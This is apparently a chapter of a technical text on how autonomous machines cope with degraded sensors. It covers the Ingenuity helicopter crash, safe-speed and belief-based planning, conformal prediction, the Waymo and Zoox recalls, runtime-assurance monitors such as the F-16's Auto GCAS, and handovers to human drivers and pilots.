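Ingenuity's designers built its camera navigation for flat ground with plenty of texture, and planned only five flights. By its 72nd flight, the helicopter had reached an area of steep sand ripples with few features. NASA's investigation found that, about 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation software could no longer find enough features to track.

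In the most likely sequence, errors in the estimated motion left the helicopter moving sideways too fast at touchdown. It hit the slope of a ripple hard, then pitched and rolled. The sudden rotation overloaded the spinning blades, and all four broke about a third of the way from the tip. The investigators had only limited flight data and later photographs, so they could not rule out every other sequence.

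None of the blockage checks would have helped, because the lens was clean and the pictures were sharp. Zhang and colleagues note that conventional camera-based motion estimates depend on, among other things, distinctive visual features, which smooth sand lacks. As on the sixth flight, the inertial unit could replace the camera only briefly, and the laser altimeter could not detect sideways motion.

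A better check counts the features the software is tracking and measures how widely they are spread across the picture. If the count falls from 100 to 5, for example, the software should report a much larger uncertainty in its speed estimate, even though each picture is flawless. Mission planners can apply the same test before take-off to pictures from orbit or earlier flights, so that they can avoid smooth ground. A warning alone would not have saved Ingenuity once it was over the ripples, since it still had to land on the sand below.

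## Choosing an action when the picture is uncertain

Detecting a degraded sensor helps only if the machine then behaves differently. Often the right response is to slow down, and engineers can calculate by how much for a road vehicle.

### Safe speed from sight distance

A vehicle should be able to stop within the distance it can reliably see. Its stopping distance d is the distance it covers during its reaction time t plus its braking distance, so d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. Solving for the speed gives v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

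For example, if a vehicle can see reliably for 50 m, reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², its highest safe speed is √(9 + 600) − 3 = 21.7 m/s, or about 78 km/h. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², that speed falls to about 57 km/h.

| Reliable sight | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 52 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 83 km/h |

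Rain can both shorten the sight distance and lengthen the braking distance. A car that goes from 100 m of sight on a dry road to 50 m on a wet one has to halve its speed, from 114 to 57 km/h, to be able to stop within the distance it can see. Driving even somewhat too fast can lead to a high-speed collision. At 100 km/h on the dry road with 50 m of sight, the car would still be doing 66 km/h when it reached the obstacle.

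The sight distance in the formula should be the distance at which the system almost always detects the smallest object that matters. If a lidar detects a loose tyre at 50 m half the time and at 30 m nearly every time, the formula should use 30 m. The reaction time should include the time the software takes to confirm a detection. Waiting 0.3 s for three more camera frames lowers the 78 km/h limit to about 73 km/h.

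The formula also assumes that the obstacle is standing still. On a single-track road, an oncoming car needs room to stop too, so with 50 m of visibility each car has 25 m in which to stop, which limits its speed to 52 km/h. A parked van that could hide a pedestrian 10 m ahead lowers the limit to 30 km/h, even in clear air.

### Planning over beliefs

Sight distance determines a safe speed for obstacles that the sensors have not yet detected. The planner also has to handle objects that the sensors have detected but not identified. For these, it needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each situation the machine might be in.

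A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for choosing actions from beliefs. It lists the possible situations, actions, sensor readings and penalties. It also gives the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the probability of each reading in each situation. Solving it produces a policy, which assigns each belief the action with the lowest expected total penalty.

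Suppose a car's camera picks up a dark shape on the road, and the software estimates a 10% chance that it is an obstacle and a 90% chance that it is a shadow. On an arbitrary scale of harm, hitting an obstacle counts as 100, stopping as 5 because of the delay and the traffic behind, and slowing as 1. A second look from closer up identifies the shape correctly 90% of the time.

- **Proceeding** has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10.
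- **Stopping** costs 5.
- **Slowing to look again** costs 1 at first. The second look indicates an obstacle in 18% of cases, half of them real, and the car then stops. In the other 82%, the chance of an obstacle falls to 1.2%, and the car proceeds. It hits a real obstacle in 1% of all cases, so the total is 1 + 0.18 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.9.

Slowing to look again is therefore the best choice. A planner that acted only on the most likely explanation would treat the shape as a shadow and drive on, which is the worst of the three choices.

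Real problems are much harder to solve exactly, because a complete plan has to give an action for every sequence of readings that might follow. With three actions and two possible readings, there are 27 plans for two decisions, about 14 million for four and over 600 trillion for five. A car's sensors can produce far more than two readings, and the car makes several decisions a second.

Engineers therefore use approximations. Some planners calculate the best action only for a sample of likely beliefs. Others represent the belief by a few hundred possible situations, simulate each a few seconds ahead and compare the results. A cruder shortcut is to assume that all uncertainty disappears after the next action. In the example, this would rate slowing at 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 instead of 2.9, because it treats the second look as perfect. That is dangerous if the sensor has degraded.

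### How a degraded sensor changes the best action

Yoon and Kim proved in *Finite Reliability Representations* (July 2026) that adding independent noise to a sensor can never make two beliefs easier to tell apart from its next reading. They measure how distinguishable the beliefs are by the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of readings. A value of 1 means that one reading is always enough for the planner to tell the beliefs apart, and 0 means that a reading doesn't help at all.

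In the example, the second look indicates an obstacle 90% of the time if there is one and 10% of the time if there isn't, a difference of 0.8. If dirt on the lens makes half of the looks no better than a coin toss, the figures become 70% and 30%, and the difference falls to 0.4. Yoon and Kim show that, in general, if a share λ of the readings no longer depends on the situation, the difference is multiplied by 1 − λ. Software can't recover the lost information from the reading afterward, but further readings or another sensor may help.

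With the dirty lens, looking again has an expected loss of 1 + 0.34 × 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 5.7, so stopping, with a loss of 5, is now better. The shape is as likely to be an obstacle as before, but a second look is now less useful. The table gives the best action for other starting probabilities of an obstacle.

| Second look is right | Proceed | Slow and look again | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | Below 1.7% | 1.7% to 25% | Above 25% |
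| 70% of the time | Below 3.7% | 3.7% to 7.8% | Above 7.8% |

The planner chooses the right action only if its sensor model accounts for the dirty lens. If the model still treats the second look as 90% reliable, the planner slows down with a calculated expected loss of 2.9, but the actual average loss is 5.7. A detector of poor visibility should therefore update the sensor model as well as raise an alarm.

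The table also illustrates Yoon and Kim's point that precision matters more for some beliefs than for others. With the clean lens, the car stops whether the chance of an obstacle is 40% or 90%, so it gains nothing by working out which. But it does need to distinguish 1% from 3%, even though the road is almost certainly clear in both cases. Yoon and Kim propose grouping beliefs into cells within which the value of each action hardly varies, and choosing one action per cell.

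The planning problem can still be large after this simplification. With costs of up to 100 per step, each step counting for 90% as much as the one before, and a tolerance of 1 unit within each cell, their simplest construction gives an upper limit of about 2,000 cells for two possible situations, 16 million for three, and over 200 billion for four. Many problems need far fewer. The guarantee is also loose, allowing a total loss of up to 20 units, four times the cost of stopping in the example.

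Degradation can also reduce the effect of a machine's actions. On ice, braking and not braking may have nearly the same result, so choosing carefully between them helps little. The planner should slow the vehicle before it reaches the ice.

### Worst-case and chance-constrained planning

Some planners set a limit on risk instead of scoring every outcome. A worst-case planner chooses a plan that is safe for every error within stated limits. A chance-constrained planner accepts a plan if the probability of a collision stays below a chosen threshold.

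Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist, and the error in its estimate of the cyclist's sideways position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. For each probability limit, the table gives the extra gap the car needs to keep the chance of an error larger than the gap below that limit.

| Accepted chance | Healthy sensor (0.2 m) | Degraded sensor (0.4 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.47 m | 0.93 m |
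| 1 in 1,000 | 0.62 m | 1.24 m |
| 1 in a million | 0.95 m | 1.90 m |

If the road leaves room for an extra 1 m gap, a car with the healthy sensor can overtake under any of these limits. A car with the degraded sensor and a limit of 1 in 1,000 has to stay behind the cyclist.

The risk limit must also be set for the right period. A car that overtakes 50 cyclists a day, with a 1 in 1,000 risk each time, will misjudge the gap about once every 20 days. To keep the daily risk at 1 in 1,000, the limit for each overtaking must be 1 in 50,000, which requires 0.82 m with the healthy sensor.

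A worst-case planner uses a limit on the error instead of probabilities. If its designers are sure that the error never exceeds 1 m, it always leaves a 1 m margin. But planning for the worst case can leave the car hardly moving. A pedestrian standing 1.5 m from the car's path and able to walk at 1.5 m/s could be in front of it within a second. To be certain of stopping in that time, with a 0.5 s reaction and braking at 6 m/s², the car would have to pass every pedestrian at 11 km/h or less. Designers usually avoid this by assuming that people on the pavement won't suddenly step out, so the plan is safe only if that assumption holds.

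Worst-case planning probably suits quantities with firm physical limits, such as a braking delay, while chance constraints suit noise that engineers have measured many times. Chance constraints are weakest at very small probabilities. The 0.95 m in the table depends on the bell curve being accurate for one-in-a-million errors, and few developers have enough data to check that. The drone experiment by Lanegger and colleagues shows that a stated standard deviation can be far off.

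### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors instead of assuming that errors follow a bell curve. Engineers test the perception model on data it was not trained on, then choose an error margin that would have covered the desired share of the errors it made.

1. Record the size of the error in each of N held-out cases.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a coverage of 1 − ε, multiply N + 1 by 1 − ε and round up to get a position in the list.
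4. Use the error at that position as the margin in new cases.

Suppose nine held-out errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2 m, and the engineers want 80% coverage. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 0.7 m. This works for any shape of error distribution because a new error from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight.

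High coverage requires a lot of data. For 95% coverage, the margin would be the tenth entry in the list, but the list has only nine, so the method can't give a finite margin. Coverage of 99.9% requires at least 999 cases, and 99.9999% requires at least 999,999. Conformal prediction therefore can't make up for the shortage of data on very rare errors, but it does make the shortage obvious.

### The "Perceive With Confidence" trials

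In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used conformal prediction to keep a four-legged robot from walking into chairs. A pre-trained neural network drew a box around each chair it detected, and the robot planned a path around the boxes. The network sometimes drew a box that was too small or in the wrong place.

A robot that leaves wider margins takes a different route and so sees the chairs from different angles. Errors measured along the old route may not match those on the new one. Dixit and colleagues avoided this by recording, for each simulated room, the smallest enlargement that would make the boxes cover every chair from all the sampled viewpoints. Each room therefore gave one error, the worst in that room. The coverage then applies to whole rooms, whichever route the robot takes.

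For a target of 85% of rooms, the margin was 0.73 m on each side, so a box 0.5 m wide grew to almost 2 m. With several chairs in a room, boxes of that size could block every path. The robot therefore treated as occupied only the space where its enlarged boxes from every viewpoint so far overlapped. If a box covers 2.0 to 4.0 m in one view and 2.8 to 4.6 m in the next, and both boxes contain the chair, the chair must be between 2.8 and 4.0 m. In a room where the margin is large enough, it is large enough for all the sampled viewpoints at once, so combining views adds no new risk.

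A simpler method, used for comparison, averaged errors over viewpoints and gave a margin of only 0.02 m. Each method had one trial in each of 30 real arrangements of four to eight chairs in an 8 m by 8 m room.

| | *Perceive With Confidence* | Averaged errors |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.73 m | 0.02 m |
| Trials without a collision | 90% | 50% |

The simpler method mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial. Both methods produced paths of similar length, so the large margin was only a small disadvantage. In simulation, the robot with the large margin had no collisions in 100 new rooms but reached its goal slightly less often than the robots with smaller margins.

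The difference between the methods is large enough to be convincing. The trials are weaker evidence that the robot meets its 85% target, because a robot safe in only 80% of rooms would do this well in about one in eight sets of 30 trials. The chairs were also stationary, and Dixit and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work. A collision in one room out of ten may be acceptable for a slow robot among chairs, but not for a car.

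### When new conditions differ from the calibration data

The coverage guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration data, the held-out cases used to set the margin. Dixit and colleagues assume this about rooms, but they set the margin in simulation and tested it in a real room, which already weakened the assumption. A glass table or a person walking past would weaken it further.

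Even when the assumption holds, the coverage is only an average. Suppose 5% of a car's trips are in fog, and its margin is large enough on 93% of clear trips but only 40% of foggy ones. The developers can correctly report overall coverage of about 90%, even though the margin is too small on most foggy trips. In a week when 30% of trips are in fog, coverage drops to 77%.

Unknown uncertainty is worse, because the calibration data contains no example of the new condition. If the developers never recorded a foggy trip, the car uses the same margin in fog as in sunshine. Adding more clear trips makes the margin more precise for clear weather but doesn't help in fog.

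Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the margin during operation. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed the idea in 2021, and in 2023 Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues used it to plan a robot's path among moving agents. In a simple version that aims for 10% of errors to exceed the margin, the software widens the margin by 0.18 m after each error that exceeds it and narrows it by 0.02 m after each error that doesn't. One widening cancels nine narrowings, so over a long run about 10% of errors exceed the margin, even if conditions change in ways nobody modelled.

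The method thus recovers the long-run average but doesn't ensure safety at a particular moment. If fog suddenly raises the necessary margin from 0.5 to 1.5 m, the software's margin becomes large enough only after six misses in a row, any of which could cause a collision. The software also has to find out afterwards how large each error was. It can do this for a forecast of where a cyclist will be in one second by checking a second later, but not for a pedestrian whom the sensors never detected.

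### Waymo's 2026 flood recall

A system can detect a hazard and still choose the wrong action. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Alphabet's Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, states that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, according to Navarro and Clayton (2026) in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, but nobody was hurt.

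The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo says the defect means a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water on a higher-speed road.

A car that may be facing impassable water should stop when driving on has a higher expected loss than stopping. Suppose entering impassable water is 100 times as bad as stopping, and driving through passable water does no harm. If stopping has a loss of 1 and the probability that the water is impassable is p, driving on has an expected loss of 100p. The car should therefore stop whenever p is above 1%. At 5%, the expected loss from driving on is five times the loss from stopping.

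Slowing down hardly changes this. If entering slowly reduced the damage by a fifth, the threshold would rise only to 1.25%. Slowing helps when it gives the sensors a clearer view and leaves the car enough room to stop, as with the dark shape on the road. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 62 m to stop, assuming a 0.5 s reaction time and wet-road braking at 3 m/s².

Waymo's filing leaves the cause field blank and gives neither the probability that the software assigned to impassable water nor the distance at which the car detected the water. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the problem to the lack of a rule that made the car stop for water. That is plausible, but it is the outlet's own interpretation. The planner may also have put a higher penalty on stopping on a fast road, because traffic behind is more dangerous there. With a stopping penalty of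 10, for instance, the car would stop only if the probability of impassable water reached 10%. This would fit a defect limited to higher-speed roads, but nothing in the filing confirms it.

A 1% threshold also works only if the software's probabilities are accurate. If developers check 100 cases in which the software correctly gave a 1% probability of impassable water, they should expect to find it in one case, but they have a 37% chance of finding it in none. They would need many more cases to tell a true rate of 1% from one of 3%. Until they have them, a fixed rule to stop at standing water of unknown depth is probably safer, though it would cause many unnecessary stops.

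On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from operating when and where flooding was more likely on higher-speed roads. These interim limits narrow the operational design domain, so a car is less likely to encounter a flood, but they do not change how it responds to one.

The limits depend on knowing where a flood is likely. On 20 May, a month after the limits took effect, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta during a storm. The Next Web reports that the company then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. CBT News' *Waymo halts Atlanta robotaxi service after vehicle drives into flooded road* quotes Waymo as saying the car had "encountered a flooded road and stopped". The car could have both stopped and got stuck if it stopped in the water.

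Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding had begun before any flash flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. No weather forecast would warn of those floods, so the car has to respond correctly when it reaches the water.

Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing the remedy, which Waymo does not appear to have published by the end of November. Waymo was still suspending service in bad weather that month. It stopped service in the Bay Area on 18 November (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026) and agreed to pause in San Francisco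 from 23 November, before more rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026).

A published remedy would not prove the problem was solved. For a separate recall over motorway construction zones, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* describes software that recognises the zones better and slows down in them. The company began to return to motorways on 25 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo withdrew from motorways again and issued a new recall.

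Stopping for water can also cause trouble. During the San Francisco storm of 18 November, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). In Atlanta, a passenger told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. It was presumably trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue, but chose a bad place to stop.

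If a blocked lane makes stopping five times as harmful, the threshold in the calculation rises from 1% to 5%. A car can avoid both the flood and the blocked lane by turning off before it reaches the water, but only if it detects the water while it still has somewhere to turn.

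## Falling back to a safe state

A fallback is the simpler behaviour a system switches to when it can no longer do its task safely. A fallback can go wrong like any other action, as it did for the taxi in the flooded church car park, so designers have to check that the parts it depends on will still work when the system switches to it.

### Four options and what each one needs

The table lists the options in order, from the smallest change to the largest.

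| Option | Illustrative example | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced ability | A shuttle bus slows down in fog | The remaining sensors, and a way to measure how much they have lost |
| Reconfigure around the failed part | A drone loses satellite navigation and uses its camera | The diagnosis of which part failed, and a good enough substitute |
| Hand over to a person | A car asks its driver to steer | The alert, the manual controls, an attentive person, and enough automation to keep driving until that person takes over |
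| Stop or land | A robotaxi pulls over | Brakes and steering, or thrust and flight controls, and a state estimate good enough to find a safe place |

Even stopping safely can require working sensors. An aircraft needs to measure its height to land itself gently, and a car needs to detect the hard shoulder to pull onto it.

Reconfiguring also often means continuing with reduced ability. Suppose the shuttle's lidar fails and its camera reliably detects pedestrians only up to 20 m away. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 3 m/s², the shuttle can go no faster than about 34 km/h according to the sight-distance formula, instead of its usual 40 km/h.

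A British Airways Boeing 747 went through a similar change after showing unreliable airspeeds at the top of its climb on a flight from London to Phoenix on 9 June 2019. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) believed that the right air data computer was at fault, although nobody could reproduce the problem. According to the AAIB bulletin quoted in AeroInside's *British Airways B744 near London on Jun 9th 2019*, the airline isolated that computer, switched to the centre one and restricted low-visibility operation. The aircraft made five more flights before the airline fully fixed the problem. The restriction was sensible because a reconfigured system has one fewer spare for the next fault, even if it performs as well as before.

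### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a design in which a simple, verified monitor can switch control from a complex, unverified controller to a verified backup. Engineers use it when they can't prove that the complex controller is safe, for example because it is a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that testing and verification before release can't guarantee that such a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. The monitor and backup are much easier to verify than the complex controller. Engineers don't have to verify them again when they update the complex controller, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021).

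In the Simplex architecture, the best-known version, each control cycle works as follows.

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as a speed and a steering angle.
2. The monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after that command.
3. If it could, the command goes to the motors.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor switches control to the backup, which performs a simple manoeuvre such as braking to a stop.
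5. The complex controller gets control back when the machine meets a release condition.

The prediction in step 2 is necessary because a machine can become unable to stay safe before it has broken any safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which no brakes could stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from that state onward. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for how far the machine can move before the next check.

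Suppose a delivery robot is approaching a wall at 10 m/s and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². Braking alone takes 10 m. The monitor checks ten times a second, the brakes take 0.2 s to respond, and the complex controller might accelerate at up to 3 m/s² before the next check.

| What happens | Distance |
|---|---|
| Robot accelerates until the next check | 1.0 m |
| Brakes respond, at 10.3 m/s | 2.1 m |
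| Robot brakes to a stop | 10.6 m |
| Total | 13.7 m |

The monitor should therefore switch when the wall is 13.7 m away. If it switched at 10 m, the robot would hit the wall at about 16 km/h.

A larger margin is safer but takes control from the better controller more often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to make these takeovers less frequent. Before operation, they calculated the conditions from which each of several backups could recover. During operation, the monitor combined these results to suit the current situation and could choose between backups. They tested the design in simulation and on a real robot following a path, with a main controller trained by imitation. The design kept the robot safe when they injected faults.

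The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case. The worst case matters more, because a late decision uses up the margin. Even the slowest decision took less than 10% of the control period.

Engineers can also do most of the checking during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup. Jäger and colleagues describe how such designs check whole sequences of commands and return to a stored safe sequence if a check doesn't finish in time. Run-time checking allows neural networks to serve as backups, but it needs more computing while the machine is moving, when its power supply or processors may already be failing.

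If the release condition in step 5 returns control as soon as the robot's state is safe again, the complex controller may speed up and trigger the brakes repeatedly. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which leave the backup in control until a separate condition is met, for example that the robot has stopped or an operator has checked it.

Another way to avoid abrupt switching is a safety filter, which changes each command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues describe its output as smooth, but Jäger and colleagues list rapid switching as one of its drawbacks, because small fluctuations near the limit can turn the safety constraints on and off. Each description is probably right for some designs and noise levels, so a developer should test the filter on the real machine.

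### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the unverified controller is the human pilot. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

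In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system's developers ranked "prevent collisions" third among its requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers decided from the results that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. At its average rate of descent, the Arizona aircraft would descend about 1,350 feet in that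 time.

Auto GCAS has a good record. It has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots, probably because it is more recent. The system was still in use in 2026, when the US Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* showed a technician working on its components.

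AFRL also states that 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies into terrain, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 74% of F-16 deaths. The individual saves are strong evidence that the system works, but confirming the 98% figure would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

### When the monitor and backup use the same bad sensor

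The delivery robot's monitor switches to the backup at the right moment only if its distance reading is accurate. If the range sensor reads 3 m too far, the monitor switches when the wall is actually 10.7 m away, and the robot hits the wall at about 13 km/h. The backup still works, since full braking needs no range sensor, but it starts too late. If the complex controller uses the same sensor, the readings won't prompt it to slow down earlier either.

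A monitor can be much less effective if it shares a sensor with the controller it checks. In another illustration, the complex controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000. If the errors are independent, about one dangerous command gets through in a million hours. If 1% of the dangerous commands result from a sensor error that also causes the monitor to miss them, about 11 get through in the same time.

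The collision-avoidance system on NASA's DART spacecraft failed in this way. Auto GCAS has a similar dependence, since it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL. In a dive like the one over Arizona, an altitude estimate 1,350 feet too high would use up all 1.5 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues mention a worse possibility, that a failed inertial navigation system could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground.

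The designers of Auto GCAS added hardware and software tests to catch such failures, and the system does not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. This rule is reasonable for a fighter whose pilot usually flies safely without help. An autonomous aircraft with the same rule would lose its protection when its main controller was also most likely to be wrong.

In an autonomous machine, it is better to give the monitor its own sensor, such as a simple radar that only measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor can also widen its margin as its data gets worse. If the robot's range error has a standard deviation of 1 m, an extra 3.1 m covers all but 1 in 1,000 errors, and the monitor switches at 16.8 m. If the standard deviation rises to 3 m, it should switch at 23 m. Widening the margin this way doesn't help with a bias that nobody has detected.

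### Handing over to a person

A handover takes time, and the machine has to stay safe until it is complete. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 90 m in a 3-second takeover, and if the driver then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 75 m to stop.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request until the driver first steers, brakes or takes the controls. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with averages for individual conditions ranging from less than 1 second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the request came with a sound or vibration. They took longer when looking away from the road, especially when holding a phone or tablet.

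Drivers under no time pressure can be much slower. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at motorway speed when they felt ready, and they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 780 m in 26 seconds. A designer who plans for the average driver will leave too little time for many others.

Drivers who respond quickly don't necessarily respond well. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with 5 seconds before an obstacle reacted sooner than drivers with 7 seconds, but generally made worse decisions. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Most of these experiments used simulators, where people expect something to happen, so drivers on real roads may well do worse after an uneventful hour.

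The car can gain time by slowing down as soon as it alerts the driver to take over. In this illustration, it brakes gently at 2 m/s² until the driver has control and then brakes hard at 6 m/s².

| Takeover time | Distance to stop at steady speed | Distance to stop with gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 165 m | 129 m |
| 10 s | 375 m | 208 m |

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. This works for a planned event, such as the end of a motorway, or for a fault that leaves the car able to drive for another 10 seconds, but not if the cameras suddenly lose their view of the road. In some of the Tesla crashes under investigation, the driver got no alert until immediately before impact.

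The person also needs to understand the problem. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) analyses an imaginary system that advises air traffic controllers on landing order. If a controller can't understand a recommendation in time, it provides no benefit. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the system or follow its advice without understanding it. The paper gives no measurements, but the same could easily happen with a vague takeover alert.

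### The British Airways A320 near Heathrow

Pilots train for handovers, but one caused by a sensor fault can still be difficult. On 6 July 2026, a British Airways Airbus A320 was approaching London Heathrow when one of the units that supply its airspeed and angle-of-attack data failed.

According to the AAIB's short preliminary notification, included in BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, the failure triggered a stall warning. The crew flew the aircraft in alternate law and declared a PAN, an urgency call one step below a Mayday. A second stall warning came at 3,000 feet, "with possible aggressive recovery". The crew upgraded the call to a Mayday and landed without further incident.

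In normal law, the A320's computers prevent the pilots from stalling the wing. In alternate law, this protection is gone and the pilots have only a warning. That warning can be wrong because the computers calculate it from the same air data, as de Vries explains in *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* (2026). The crew therefore had to fly without the protection while judging whether the warning was real. Near the ground, it is dangerous to follow a false warning or ignore a true one.

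The AAIB has not said that the aircraft stalled or what caused the failure. The notification also does not explain why one failure led to alternate law. An A320 has three of these units and can normally keep its protections after losing one, so a second unit may have been unavailable, or the computers may have been unable to determine which unit was right. De Vries mentions a descent to about 2,200 feet during the recovery, but that figure comes from other news reports, not from the investigators.

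A crew can act on a false warning, as happened on the Boeing 747 flight in 2019. Bad airspeed data set off the stall warning, and the pilots carried out the stall procedure as well as the one for unreliable airspeed. The AAIB found that the stall procedure had not been required. The pilots were at the top of the climb, so they had far more height to spare than the A320 crew.

Both crews landed safely, unlike the crew of Air France 447, who also lost reliable airspeed readings and their automatic protections. The more useful lesson for designers is that a person who receives control because the air data is bad needs at least one indication that doesn't depend on that data, such as pitch and engine thrust, or an airspeed estimated from satellite data.

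### Stopping

If no person can take over, an automated vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available at the time, and that depends on where the vehicle stops. A hard shoulder is usually safer than a traffic lane, and a car park is safer than either, but the vehicle has to drive further with the fault to reach a safer place.

Suppose a robotaxi develops a fault on a motorway, and stopping immediately would block a lane for ten minutes. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use that lane, about 167 will approach the robotaxi in that time. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, the chance of a crash is about 1.7%. Driving another kilometre to an exit is the better choice as long as the chance of a similar crash on the way is below 1.7%.

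Poor visibility makes a stopped vehicle more dangerous. In smoke with 50 m of visibility, a human driver who arrives at 90 km/h, reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² will hit a stationary car at about 78 km/h. If the car ahead is still moving at 36 km/h, the same driver can slow to its speed with about 9 m to spare. The slow car needs about 13 m to stop, so it can avoid a stationary obstacle if its sensors detect it at least that far ahead. Driving slowly out of the smoke can therefore be safer than stopping in it, though not if the car's sensors detect nothing.

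A stopped car can also block people who urgently need to pass. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox came to a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed with NHTSA, the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and emergency responders placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

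Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles on public roads because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. It first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires, then released new software on 15 July. The company found no similar events among its other cars. Its report leaves the cause field blank, so it is unclear whether the car failed to detect the smoke at first or detected it and underestimated the danger.

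The car was already inside the scene when it stopped. Stopping there may have prevented a collision, but it left an empty vehicle where emergency crews were working. The car needed a person's help to leave, and remote guidance depends on a data link and the vehicle's sensors. Thick smoke can hide the road from both the remote guide and the software, so designers should not count remote help as an independent backup in such conditions.

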